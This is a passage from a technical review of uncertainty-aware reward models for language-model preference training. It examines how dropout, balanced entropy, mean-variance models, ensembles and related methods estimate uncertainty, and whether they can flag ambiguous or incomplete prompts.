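*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models, attributes this to the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the reward as a fixed number and puts all the randomness into the choice between the responses. Once the two rewards are known, no aleatoric uncertainty is left to estimate.

When the passes agree, ranking pairs by aleatoric uncertainty is the same as ranking them by how small the reward gap is. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking by reward gap did slightly worse than chance at detecting diverging preferences. They tested different reward models, but dropout doesn't fix the cause, which is that a model can wrongly learn a large gap for a divisive pair. Most passes will then return a large gap, and the aleatoric uncertainty will be low.

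A developer who scores the reward model's own training set should also expect the low epistemic uncertainty that Lee and colleagues saw, even for prompts that would produce high uncertainty in a model that hadn't trained on them. Scoring pairs held out from training would be a fairer test.

### Balanced entropy

Lee and colleagues wanted one number that reflects both kinds of uncertainty, and chose balanced entropy. Woo, a co-author, had introduced this measure in *Active Learning in Bayesian Neural Networks with Balanced Entropy Learning Principle* for choosing which data points to label. For a preference pair, it is

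B = [m h(P⁺) + (1 − m) h(P⁻) + H(m)] / [H(m) + log 2],

where m is the average preference probability for the chosen response and h is differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities. P⁺ is the preference probability as the model would see it after one more annotator picked the chosen response. Its density is p f(p) / m, so high values of p gain weight. P⁻ is the counterpart after one more annotator picked the rejected response. Lee and colleagues found no closed formula for these differential entropies and approximated them numerically in 10,000 steps.

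The formula is simpler than it looks. If we write out the densities and collect terms, the numerator becomes

h(P) + aleatoric uncertainty,

where h(P) is the differential entropy of the preference probability itself. It equals 0 if all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and it falls without limit as the passes bunch together. Balanced entropy is thus high when the passes are spread out and the choice is close to even.

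Because B can be very negative, Lee and colleagues usually report its exponential, U = exp(B). Their formula limits U to about 1.65, because differential entropy can't exceed 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 and B therefore can't exceed one half. The range they give for U, 0 to e (about 2.72), is too wide.

Some values calculated from the formula show how U behaves:

| Mean reward gap μ | Spread s across passes | Aleatoric | Epistemic | U |
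|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The first row shows a problem with using U to find ambiguous prompts. The model in that row has learned almost perfectly that annotators split evenly, which is the ideal prediction for the Giants pair. Yet U is about as low as in the last row, where annotators clearly prefer one response. This happens because balanced entropy increases with spread, and spread shrinks as a reward model becomes more certain that a pair is divisive.

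In practice the spread is rarely that small. The values Lee and colleagues report for individual pairs imply an s of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and at that level U mostly follows the reward gap. On Anthropic-Helpful, U correlated at 0.84 with aleatoric uncertainty and 0.72 with epistemic uncertainty, while the two uncertainties correlated at only 0.29 with each other.

Lee and colleagues also show that pairs with the same reward gap can have very different values of U, which they take as evidence that uncertainty adds information to the reward. It does, but at a fixed mean gap only s can change U, so the added information is about disagreement between passes. This could help detect incomplete or otherwise unfamiliar prompts, but there is less reason to expect it to help with ambiguous ones, where the passes should agree on an even split.

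### Scoring a response that has no partner

All of these formulas need two responses, but datasets for instruction tuning, where a language model learns to imitate example answers, have only one per prompt. Lee and colleagues treat the missing rejected response as empty, so the preference probability represents the chance that an annotator would prefer the given response to no response.

The assumption has the advantage that, if the model actually scores an empty response to the same prompt, subtracting that score cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards and makes scores on different prompts easier to compare. But preference datasets probably contain few empty responses, so the baseline could be unreliable.

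A bigger problem for detecting unclear prompts is that the comparison no longer involves two readings. If the response is a detailed answer about the football Giants, an annotator who was thinking of baseball may still prefer it to a blank page, and so may everyone else. U is then low despite the ambiguity, because the annotators don't disagree.

The remainder mostly measures how high the reward is. Lee and colleagues scored 10,000 GPT-4 responses from Open-Orca, an instruction-tuning dataset, and found that U fell as the reward rose. They also compared the 500 responses with the highest U to the 500 with the lowest. The low-U responses were often long, while high U had no relation to length. Their explanation is that longer responses tend to receive higher rewards, which lowers U.

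This bias could make incomplete prompts in particular harder to detect. For the bug-fix request with no function attached, a reward model that favours length would give two pages of invented code a higher reward and a lower U than one line asking for the function, so the faulty prompt would go undetected. The answer "Paris" to a clear question about the capital of France could get a high U because it is short.

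Lee and colleagues knew that the empty-response assumption introduces bias. They warn that using U directly as a training weight for single responses could have uncontrolled effects, so they gave it only a small role there.

### What the inspected examples contain

In the largest inspection they describe, Lee and colleagues compare 500 high-U and 500 low-U responses, which they chose by rank rather than by a cut-off on U. They report the finding about length from this comparison. They don't report how many queries in either group were unclear or incomplete, so the comparison can't show whether such queries are more common where U is high.

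They give three examples from Anthropic-Helpful to show what high and low uncertainty mean. All three are preference pairs, so none relies on the empty-response assumption.

| Last user message | Chosen and rejected responses | Label given by Lee and colleagues | U | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Probability of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies that a US government department is racist | A claim that the evidence can't be shown; a story about a shooting | Informative, high uncertainty | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
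| Thanks the assistant | "You're welcome!"; "You are welcome." | Ambiguous, high uncertainty | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Objects to a rude reply about sugar-free cake | An insult; an apology with baking advice | Bad, probably mislabelled | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.00009 | 0.0049 |

Lee and colleagues call only the second example ambiguous, but its prompt is clear. A user says thank you, and both responses are the same polite phrase, so the ambiguity is in which response to prefer. As with the earlier question about the capital of France, the uncertainty has a cause other than an ambiguous prompt. The model gives this example nearly the highest uncertainty of the three.

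The first example is closer to an unclear prompt, because the user makes a statement and requests nothing. But its difficulty seems to come from the responses, since neither answers the objection well. Lee and colleagues include it to illustrate that high uncertainty doesn't always indicate bad data. However, its four values are almost the same as those of the thank-you pair, so no cut-off on any of these measures could remove pairs like the thank-you pair and keep pairs like this one.

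The third pair shows that low uncertainty does not guarantee quality. The reward model predicts with near certainty that annotators would prefer the apology, yet the dataset labels the insult as chosen. A filter that deleted high-U pairs would remove the harmless exchange of thanks and keep this one. Finding it also requires the direction of the preference, so Lee and colleagues suggest looking for bad examples where both the uncertainty and the predicted probability of the chosen response are low.

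Three hand-picked pairs can show what a measure detects in particular cases, but not how often it detects it. None of the three has an ambiguous or incomplete prompt in the sense used here, so they give no direct support for using U to find such prompts. Lee and colleagues used U mainly to order and weight training data, and didn't set out to find such prompts.

### Accuracy and trust

The quality of an uncertainty estimate is limited by how well the model has learned preferences. Lee and colleagues measured their model's accuracy on held-out comparisons and separately reported the average aleatoric uncertainty of each training dataset.

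| Dataset | Training comparisons | Held-out accuracy | Average aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-Helpful | 145,978 | 74.0% | 0.617 |
| Anthropic-Helpful | 118,261 | 67.8% | 0.573 |
| OpenAI-Summarize | 92,858 | 69.0% | 0.478 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 42,510 | 50.1% | 0.037 |
| Synthetic-GPT-J | 33,143 | not listed | 0.005 |

On a sixth dataset, a version of Databricks' Dolly that was not in the training mix, accuracy was 84.6%. Lee and colleagues built the dataset by having GPT-4 choose between answers from ChatGPT and answers written by people, and ChatGPT won 9,914 of the 11,911 comparisons that had a winner. If the test pairs have the same proportions, always picking ChatGPT's answer would give 83% accuracy, which is nearly as high.

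With an accuracy of 67.8% on Anthropic-Helpful, the model ranks about one pair in three differently from the label. Some labels are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall short of 100%. But a model with this accuracy will also produce small score gaps on pairs where it fails to detect a difference that annotators saw. Those pairs also get high aleatoric uncertainty, and the estimate doesn't distinguish them from pairs on which people disagree.

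The most worrying result is for Anthropic-Harmless. The model's average aleatoric uncertainty on the training data was 0.037, which is possible only if it gives its preferred response a probability of at least 97% on average. Yet its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset was 50.1%, about the same as chance. A model can therefore have low uncertainty on its training set and still be unable to predict preferences on new pairs. These figures don't prove that the model was confidently wrong on the held-out pairs, because the uncertainty was measured on training data.

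The way the dataset was made may explain this. GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses in the version of Anthropic-Harmless that Lee and colleagues used for training. The model may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style, which would make the training pairs easy but wouldn't help with held-out pairs if those kept their original responses. Style could also explain the 0.005 figure for Synthetic-GPT-J, but this is a guess because no accuracy is available for that dataset. In either case, the aleatoric estimate would reflect how easily the model can tell the two responses apart, so a dataset full of unclear prompts could still score close to 0.

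Uncertainty is a poor guide to accuracy across datasets. BeaverTails-Helpful has the highest average uncertainty and also the best accuracy in the table. Within Anthropic-Helpful, as expected, pairs with higher aleatoric uncertainty or higher balanced entropy had lower prediction accuracy, and the trend for epistemic uncertainty was similar but weaker. Comparing uncertainty between prompts from one source is therefore safer than applying the same standard to a mixture of sources.

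Evidence on dropout is mixed. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) describes Monte Carlo dropout as easy to implement and efficient on large models but "often poorly calibrated". *RewardUQ* reports more favourable results for reward models. Its dropout method differs from that of Lee and colleagues. It applies dropout just before the last layer of a language model trained with DPO, and derives the reward from the probabilities the model gives to each response. Tests on two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, compared predicted preference probabilities with actual preferences. The average error was below 0.1 for every method, including dropout.

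No method in *RewardUQ* was best in all settings, and the model's size and starting point mattered most. Many methods improved when they started from a model tuned to predict rewards, whereas Lee and colleagues started from a general chat model. This may have hurt their results less than it would have with other methods, because methods that train the whole network, such as the dropout method in the comparison, depended less on the starting point.

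Even well-calibrated uncertainty could come entirely from causes other than unclear prompts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measured how disagreement between two reward models trained from different random seeds correlated with response quality. The correlation was close to zero (−0.05) on ordinary responses, but −0.70 on responses generated to be unusual and to provoke disagreement. If dropout behaves the same way, large disagreement between passes may reveal a garbled or truncated prompt, but small differences in disagreement between ordinary prompts would be mostly noise.

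## Reward models that predict a distribution, and ensembles

Dropout produces a spread of scores from a reward model trained to give only one score per response. Other methods train the model to predict a spread, compare the scores of several models, or measure how far an input lies from the training data. Some of these estimates mainly reflect disagreement among annotators, which could reveal ambiguous prompts, and others mainly reflect unfamiliar input.

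### A mean and a variance for each score

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan et al., 2024) introduced URM, a reward model that predicts a normal distribution for each score. The final layer of an ordinary reward model outputs one number, while URM's outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, and the sum of the attribute variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

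Lou and colleagues started from 8-billion-parameter Llama models that other developers had already tuned as reward models, and trained them on the attribute ratings in HelpSteer2. For a rating R, the likelihood loss is, apart from a constant,

log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²).

The first term penalises a wide distribution, and the second penalises a rating that is many standard deviations from the mean. Over many ratings, the loss is smallest when s² equals their average squared distance from μ. If every annotator gives a response a 3, the best prediction is a mean of 3 with s close to 0. If half give it a 1 and half a 5, the mean is still 3 but s should be 2. An answer to the Giants question that covers only football could easily split annotators this way. In principle, this variance can capture ambiguity that a single score does not show.

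The variance can reflect disagreement between raters only if the training data contain it, though, and the public version of HelpSteer2 has only combined ratings and omits the most divisive pairs. Lou and colleagues probably used that version. If so, their training data contained little evidence of disagreement, and the variance would mostly measure the model's error in predicting the combined rating, whatever the cause.

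Lou and colleagues also tried a regression loss, which draws a score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. On average, this penalty is (R − μ)² + s², so reducing s always lowers it, even for a response that divides annotators. In training, s fell to about 0.01. They suggest that the remaining s reflects the model's familiarity with the input. They used the likelihood version to study uncertainty.

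The regression version nevertheless scored higher on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. It scored 92.9 to the other version's 91.7 when trained from one starting model, and 89.9 to 87.6 when trained from the other. A developer who chose the version with the higher benchmark score would get worse uncertainty estimates.

### An ensemble of three, tested on arithmetic

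URME, the ensemble version, consists of three URMs with different random seeds, different starting values in the final layer and different batches of training data. Lou and colleagues calculate two measures from it:

- the largest difference between the rewards that any two members give to a response;
- the largest variance that any one member predicts, combined over the attributes.

Only the first measures disagreement between models. Suppose all three members predict a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for the football answer. The first measure is then 0 and the second is high, as they should be for an ambiguous prompt that the models understand well. If the members instead predict means of 1, 3 and 5 with small standard deviations, the first measure is high and the second is low, which suggests that the models lack knowledge.

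To test these measures on inputs unlike the training data, Lou and colleagues used multiplication of randomly generated numbers, because language models are known to be poor at it. In one of their three examples, the problem is 233 × 6124 and the response is 1426892. Both measures and the variance from URM were much higher on the multiplications than on examples from HelpSteer2.

This test concerns the model's lack of knowledge rather than ambiguity in the prompts. The three multiplications are clear and the answers given are all correct, so annotators with a calculator would have no reason to disagree. A pure estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should have been close to 0. URM's variance rose instead, which shows that it also responds to unfamiliar material.

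The HelpSteer2 examples weaken the case for using these measures to detect unclear prompts. In one of the three, a user asks for code for a software plugin and promises to give the requirements one by one, but hasn't given any yet. The response asks for the first requirement. This is the closest the test comes to an incomplete prompt, yet it is in the group with low average uncertainty. A cut-off that separated the two groups would flag the multiplications but not the plugin request. Six examples can't establish how the measures behave in general, but they give no reason to expect high values on unclear prompts.

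Lou and colleagues also checked rewards on 2,000 held-out prompts and found that the rewards were more accurate when uncertainty was low. They then used uncertainty to filter training data, which only requires that high uncertainty indicate unreliable rewards. To detect unclear prompts, we would also need to know why the rewards are unreliable.

### Training on the annotators' disagreement

Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-variance model on the individual annotations in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so the disagreement was part of the training signal. Their model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards. For responses A and B, the difference in reward then has

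mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B,

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. Annotators tend to judge similar responses alike, so Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. They use ρ only in training, since the share of ties is unknown for a new pair.

The next step converts the difference into a probability for each label annotators could choose. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference for A. Negative differences work the same way for B. The area under the normal curve in each range is the predicted probability of that label. Training reduces the KL divergence between these probabilities and the labels annotators chose.

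Some calculated values show what this adds. In each row, the two responses have the same mean reward:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

The first row fits two correct answers about the capital of France, and the last fits the football and baseball answers to the Giants question. An ordinary reward model would give all three pairs a gap of 0.

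The model is an imperfect fit for ambiguous prompts because its training formula, which was designed for similar responses, only allows a correlation ρ from 0 to 1 between two rewards. An annotator who reads the prompt as being about football will rate the football answer high and the baseball answer low, so the two rewards should be negatively correlated. The model can compensate by predicting larger variances.

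To detect diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues calculate

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(s_A + s_B),

where λ is a weight they tuned on 500 separate examples. A low value means that the average rewards are close together, the distributions are wide, or both.

They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 that predicts what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. They measure divisiveness by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. If the classifier predicts that 40% of annotators would give the football answer a 1 and 40% would give it a 5, the product is 0.16. If it predicts that everyone would give a 3, the product is 0. The classifier can represent annotators split into two camps, which a normal distribution can't do because it has a single peak in the middle. The classifier also works on a single response, without the empty-response assumption that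 Lee and colleagues made for dropout.

Both models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-value models | 0.64–0.66 | 0.40–0.49 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Mean-variance, trained only on which response won | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
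| Mean-variance, trained on all labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way rating classifier | not tested | not tested | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Accuracy is the share of annotators' preferences that the model predicts correctly, and AUROC measures how well it detects diverging preferences. The second row uses an earlier loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which treats the rewards as independent and ignores both ties and the strength of preferences. With that loss, the model was barely better than chance at predicting preferences. Training on the full set of labels eliminated this drop in accuracy and improved detection on MultiPref, but raised AUROC on HelpSteer2 by only 0.009.

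### What an AUROC of 0.6 means in practice

These results are better than those of single-value models, but they are weak. At an AUROC of 0.615, the detector ranks a divisive pair below an agreed one nearly four times in ten. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 pairs and inspects the 100 that look most divisive. If the scores of divisive and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and significant preferences in both directions are as common as in each dataset, the developer should expect roughly this:

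| Dataset and model | Divisive pairs in the 1,000 | Divisive pairs in the top 100 | Divisive pairs in a random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, mean-variance | 110 | 20 | 11 |
| HelpSteer2, mean-variance | 150 | 22 | 15 |
| HelpSteer2, rating classifier | 150 | 30 | 15 |

Even with the best model, 70 of the 100 flagged pairs would be false alarms, and 120 of the 150 divisive pairs would go unflagged.

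The yield is lower still for unclear prompts, because underspecification contributed to only 22% of the diverging HelpSteer2 pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. At that rate, only about 7 of the 100 flagged pairs would be divisive because of the prompt. The training labels don't record what caused a disagreement, so the model can't learn the cause from them.

The figures are also imprecise. A test set of 500 pairs would contain only about 55 to 75 with significant preferences in both directions, so each AUROC would have a margin of error of roughly 0.07 to 0.08. The mean-variance result on HelpSteer2, 0.582, is therefore only just distinguishable from chance, and the classifier's lead over it could be partly luck.

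Still, of the estimators in this section, these two seem the most likely to respond to unclear prompts. They learn from real disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues tested them against it on new pairs. How they respond to unfamiliar prompts is unknown, since the test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs.

### Overlapping distributions

Few datasets include several annotators' labels for each pair. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* describes a model, PURM, that learns a mean and a standard deviation for each response from ordinary preference pairs with one label each. It takes the Bradley-Terry probability and averages it over both reward distributions:

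P(A preferred to B) = E[σ(z)], where z is normal with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B².

Here σ is again the sigmoid function. Training estimates the average by drawing random values of z, then adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the recorded preferences more likely.

Because the sigmoid is curved, training increases the standard deviation where the model's ranking conflicts with the labels. If the model already ranks the chosen response higher, a wide distribution lowers the predicted probability of the label, so training narrows the distribution. If the model ranks the rejected response higher, a wide distribution raises that probability, so training widens the distribution.

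An evenly split pair gives the model very little information about how wide its reward distributions should be. If the two means are equal, the predicted probability is 0.50 whatever the standard deviations are, so narrow and wide distributions have the same loss. Unequal means cause a similar problem, since a gap of 1 with no spread and a gap of 2 with a spread of about 2.8 both predict a preference of 0.73. The model can learn to distinguish these cases only indirectly, from other pairs. Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this problem because their labels distinguish ties from strong preferences.

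PURM doesn't use the standard deviation as its measure of uncertainty. It uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions and ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). For two normal distributions, the coefficient is

√[2 s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)] × exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / [4(s₁² + s₂²)] ).

The uncertainty of a response is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of many other responses, most of them to different prompts. Overlap is used rather than standard deviation because a wide distribution can still be clearly separate from the others. Penalising uncertain rewards in reinforcement learning also produced a better language model when uncertainty was measured by overlap than by standard deviation.

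Overlap is less suitable for detecting unclear prompts, as a few calculated values show. The comparison response in each row has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Mean reward | Standard deviation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.52 |

This measure gives the highest uncertainty to a response with an average reward and a narrow distribution, because many other responses resemble it. A response that divides annotators, with the same mean but a wider distribution, gets a lower uncertainty. The measure also compares rewards across prompts, even though adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

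The PURM paper tested for aleatoric uncertainty by reversing the labels on a growing share of the training pairs and training a new model each time. PURM's average uncertainty rose until about half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, because a dataset with every label reversed is consistent again. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models did not show this pattern, and neither did an earlier method that predicts variances with several output layers.

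The test shows that PURM responds to noise in a dataset as a whole, but not that it can identify the noisy pairs, because the result is averaged over all pairs. The predicted standard deviations may not have contributed. With half the labels reversed, there is no preference left to learn, so the mean rewards should move closer together, which would make the distributions overlap more even if their standard deviations stayed the same. Wu saw a similar effect in ordinary reward models, whose average reward gap shrank as more labels were swapped. A more informative experiment would reverse half the labels for one recognisable type of prompt and check whether uncertainty rises only for those prompts.

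In a separate test, PURM's uncertainty was higher on five specialised datasets than on general chat. Two covered mathematics, one covered law, and the other two were in Chinese and Japanese. PURM's uncertainty therefore rises with both label noise and unfamiliar material, so a high value doesn't show which is the cause.

### Separating preference strength from distance

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate numbers for the two kinds of uncertainty. Its reward model reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs one score that estimates the reward gap between the responses.

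They chose pairs because Bradley-Terry rewards include an arbitrary constant. Suppose one member of an ensemble gives two responses rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 13 and 11. The members differ by 10 on each response, which looks like high uncertainty, but both score the first response exactly 2 points above the second. Disagreement over single responses is therefore hard to interpret in a Bradley-Terry ensemble. Lou and colleagues largely avoid this problem because annotators' ratings fix the scale.

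The method is a spectral-normalized Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that bases predictions on similarity to the training examples and becomes less certain further away from them. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch its input, which helps to keep distances inside the network meaningful. The model works in four steps:

1. The network turns the prompt and the two responses into a vector h.
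2. A fixed layer with random weights turns h into a list of features φ, which approximate a Gaussian process.
3. A weighted sum of the features gives g, the strength of the preference.
4. A further calculation gives u, which grows with distance from the training data.

The last step uses u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ), where λ is a scaling factor and Σ is a matrix computed in one extra pass through the training data after the weights are final. The value of u is close to 1 for a pair whose features are common in the training data and larger for a pair with unusual features. The model then divides g by u, which moves its predictions towards an even split when the input is unfamiliar. This method needs only one model and one pass per pair, whereas dropout needs many passes and an ensemble needs several models.

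Xu and colleagues treat g as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty and u as the measure of epistemic uncertainty, so an ambiguous prompt should produce a g close to 0. But g, like any reward gap, is also close to 0 when two responses are equally good.

The distance u would not help detect ambiguous prompts of a familiar kind, and could be misleading. Each training pair lowers u for similar pairs, and its weight in the calculation is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference. That weight is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 for a gap of 3, so pairs with a predicted preference near 0.5 lower u the most. If the training data contained many questions like the one about the Giants, u would be low for another such question. An incomplete prompt could have a high u, but only if fragments were rare in the training data.

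Xu and colleagues trained the model on 6,766 pairs from a version of HelpSteer2. The extra layer lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. On average, u was higher on the RewardBench and RM-Bench benchmarks than on HelpSteer2 pairs, including those held out from training. Xu and colleagues report correlations between u and accuracy of −0.21 and −0.23 on the two benchmarks. With thousands of pairs, these correlations are almost certainly not due to chance, but u explains only about 5% of the variation in whether the model ranks a pair correctly.

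They use u to decide which pairs to send to a stronger model. They deliberately leave g out of that decision because a better judge can't settle a question on which people differ. The method is therefore designed to find what the reward model doesn't know. They didn't test it on prompts chosen for being unclear.

### A comparison of four methods

Most of these studies used their own data and their own measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. *RewardUQ* puts four common methods through the same evaluation:

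| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Base language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 small networks that share one language model | Fixed |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small add-on weights throughout the language model | Adapted |
| Dropout with DPO | 20 random dropout patterns before the last layer | Trained |
| Bayesian linear head | A probability distribution over the weights of one final layer | Fixed |

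The comparison leaves out models that predict a mean and a variance, because it treats uncertainty about rewards as purely epistemic. It therefore can't show whether PURM or the models by Lou and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are better than these four.

Each method returns a reward and a margin of uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The ranking score rewards a method for being confident when it is right and penalises it for being confident when it is wrong:

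score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that were confident. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of the others. Its score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. A confident mistake costs more than a confident correct answer gains, because mistakes are fewer.

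The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets, ranging from about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads did better when trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

The researchers compared starting from Qwen 3, a family of general language models, with starting from versions already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The two methods that keep the base model fixed did much better with the tuned versions, but they did worse than the other two methods when they started from the general models. Larger base models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

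The Bayesian linear head illustrates how little such a score reveals about unclear prompts. If z is the base model's representation of a prompt and response, the uncertainty is

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training pairs, and λI is a constant term that keeps the calculation stable. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" changes the sign of both brackets, so their product stays the same. Since the base model is fixed, the method that most often came first would give the same uncertainty whether annotators had agreed on every training pair or chosen at random. It could therefore detect an incomplete prompt only if the prompt's representation were unusual.

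The two models whose calibration was discussed in the previous section also gave reliable upper and lower limits on their predicted probabilities, with an average error below 0.01. The smaller model gave more predictions near 0.50 and was slightly overconfident when its predictions were further from 0.50. The ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter general model did worst, with a much larger error in the limits.

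This reliability comes partly from the design, because the researchers first discarded settings that were poorly calibrated on a validation set. Calibration is also a weak test of whether a model can detect ambiguous prompts. The researchers counted every pair in both orders, so a model that always predicted 0.50 would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would give the Giants question and the capital-of-France question the same uncertainty.

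## From scored responses to a judgement about the prompt

The estimates described so far apply to a single response or a pair of responses. To flag a prompt, a developer has to collect several responses to it, score them and combine the scores into one number. That number could reflect both how much annotators would disagree about each response and how much the responses differ in quality.

Both contribute to the variance of a rating when we pick one response and one annotator at random. If the ratings of a response have mean μ and variance s², then

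total variance = average of s² + variance of μ,

where both terms on the right run over the possible responses to the prompt. Suppose a model gives two responses to each of three familiar prompts, and annotators rate them from 1 to 5:

| Prompt | Ratings of first response | Ratings of second response | Disagreement (average s²) | Scatter (variance of μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Giants and the playoffs | Half 1, half 5 | Half 1, half 5 | 4 | 0 |
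| Fix a function that is missing | All 5 | All 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The capital of France | All 5 | All 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the first response asks for the function and the second invents one. The two unclear prompts have the same total variance, but measuring disagreement would detect only the Giants question, and measuring scatter would detect only the incomplete prompt.

### Averaging over several models' answers

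Zhang and colleagues estimated disagreement for the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. They wanted to remove prompts that divide people, because the language models that act as judges on such benchmarks tend to name a winner even when people are split. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the answers of the five language models with the highest WildBench ratings.
2. For each answer, calculate the five-way rating classifier's measure of divisiveness, the predicted probability of a 1 times that of a 5.
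3. Average the five products.

The product can't exceed 0.25. Suppose three of the five answers to the Giants question cover only football and get 0.16 each, while the other two cover both teams and get 0.01 each. The average is 0.10, compared with 0.16 if all five had covered only one team. Ambiguity is therefore harder to detect this way when the models handle it well. Taking the highest product instead of the average would avoid this, but then one strange answer would be enough to flag a clear prompt.

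The method's main advantage is that it can detect ambiguity even when the answers don't differ. If all five models assume football, comparing their answers won't reveal the other reading, but annotators can still disagree about how good each answer is.

Averaging also reduces random error, though probably not by much. The classifier is weak, and its errors on five answers to one prompt are likely to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the typical error by 23%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent. The product also misses milder disagreement, since it is 0 for a response that half the annotators rate 2 and half rate 4. And a prompt can divide annotators for any of the reasons in the earlier taxonomy, including refusals and style, so a high average doesn't mean that the prompt is unclear.

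### Sampling many responses from one model

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, use scatter instead. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences or RIP, came mainly from Meta and rests on two hypotheses about low-quality prompts:

- They tend to produce low-quality responses, because an unclear or contradictory request leads to inaccurate answers.
- They tend to produce responses that vary more, because the model has to fill gaps in the request and some guesses suit the user better than others.

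"Low-quality" is broader than "unclear" here, since it also covers nonsensical text.

In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they intended to train. A reward model called ArmoRM scored every response. The response with the highest reward became the chosen one and the response with the lowest reward became the rejected one, so no annotator compared them. RIP then takes three measures:

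| Measure | Sign of a low-quality prompt | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the rejected response | Low | Poor responses |
| Length of the rejected response | Short | Poor responses |
| Reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses | Large | Varied responses |

A prompt has to pass on all three to stay in the training data.

None of these measures the reward model's own uncertainty. The gap reflects how much the language model's responses differ, so it could be large even if the reward model were certain of all 64 scores. Errors in the scores also widen the gap. If the errors vary as much as the true quality of the responses does, the gap will be about 1.4 times as large as it would be with perfect scores.

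The case for using length comes largely from training. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which the length of responses, including rejected ones, was strongly correlated with the quality of the trained model. But length can mislead as a sign of unclear prompts. If the reward model favours long responses, a one-line reply asking for the missing function may well be rejected even though it is the best response, and RIP would then remove the prompt because that reply is short. RIP could remove a clear request for a short answer for the same reason, and it did remove most of a group of prompts that explicitly asked for a very short message.

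A hard prompt can also look like a low-quality one. Among 64 attempts at a hard but well-posed maths problem, some will be right and others badly wrong, so the gap is large and the lowest reward is low. Yu and colleagues accept that prompts with large gaps are "not necessarily low-quality". Many of those they examined were technical questions, and they suggest that missing detail made the responses vary.

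### How the gap depends on the number of samples

The more responses a developer samples, the further apart the best and worst will be, even if the prompt stays the same. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected gap grows as follows:

| Responses sampled | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Typical error of the gap | Typical error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 76% | 76% |
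| 8 | 2.8 | 29% | 27% |
| 32 | 4.1 | 17% | 13% |
| 64 | 4.7 | 14% | 9% |

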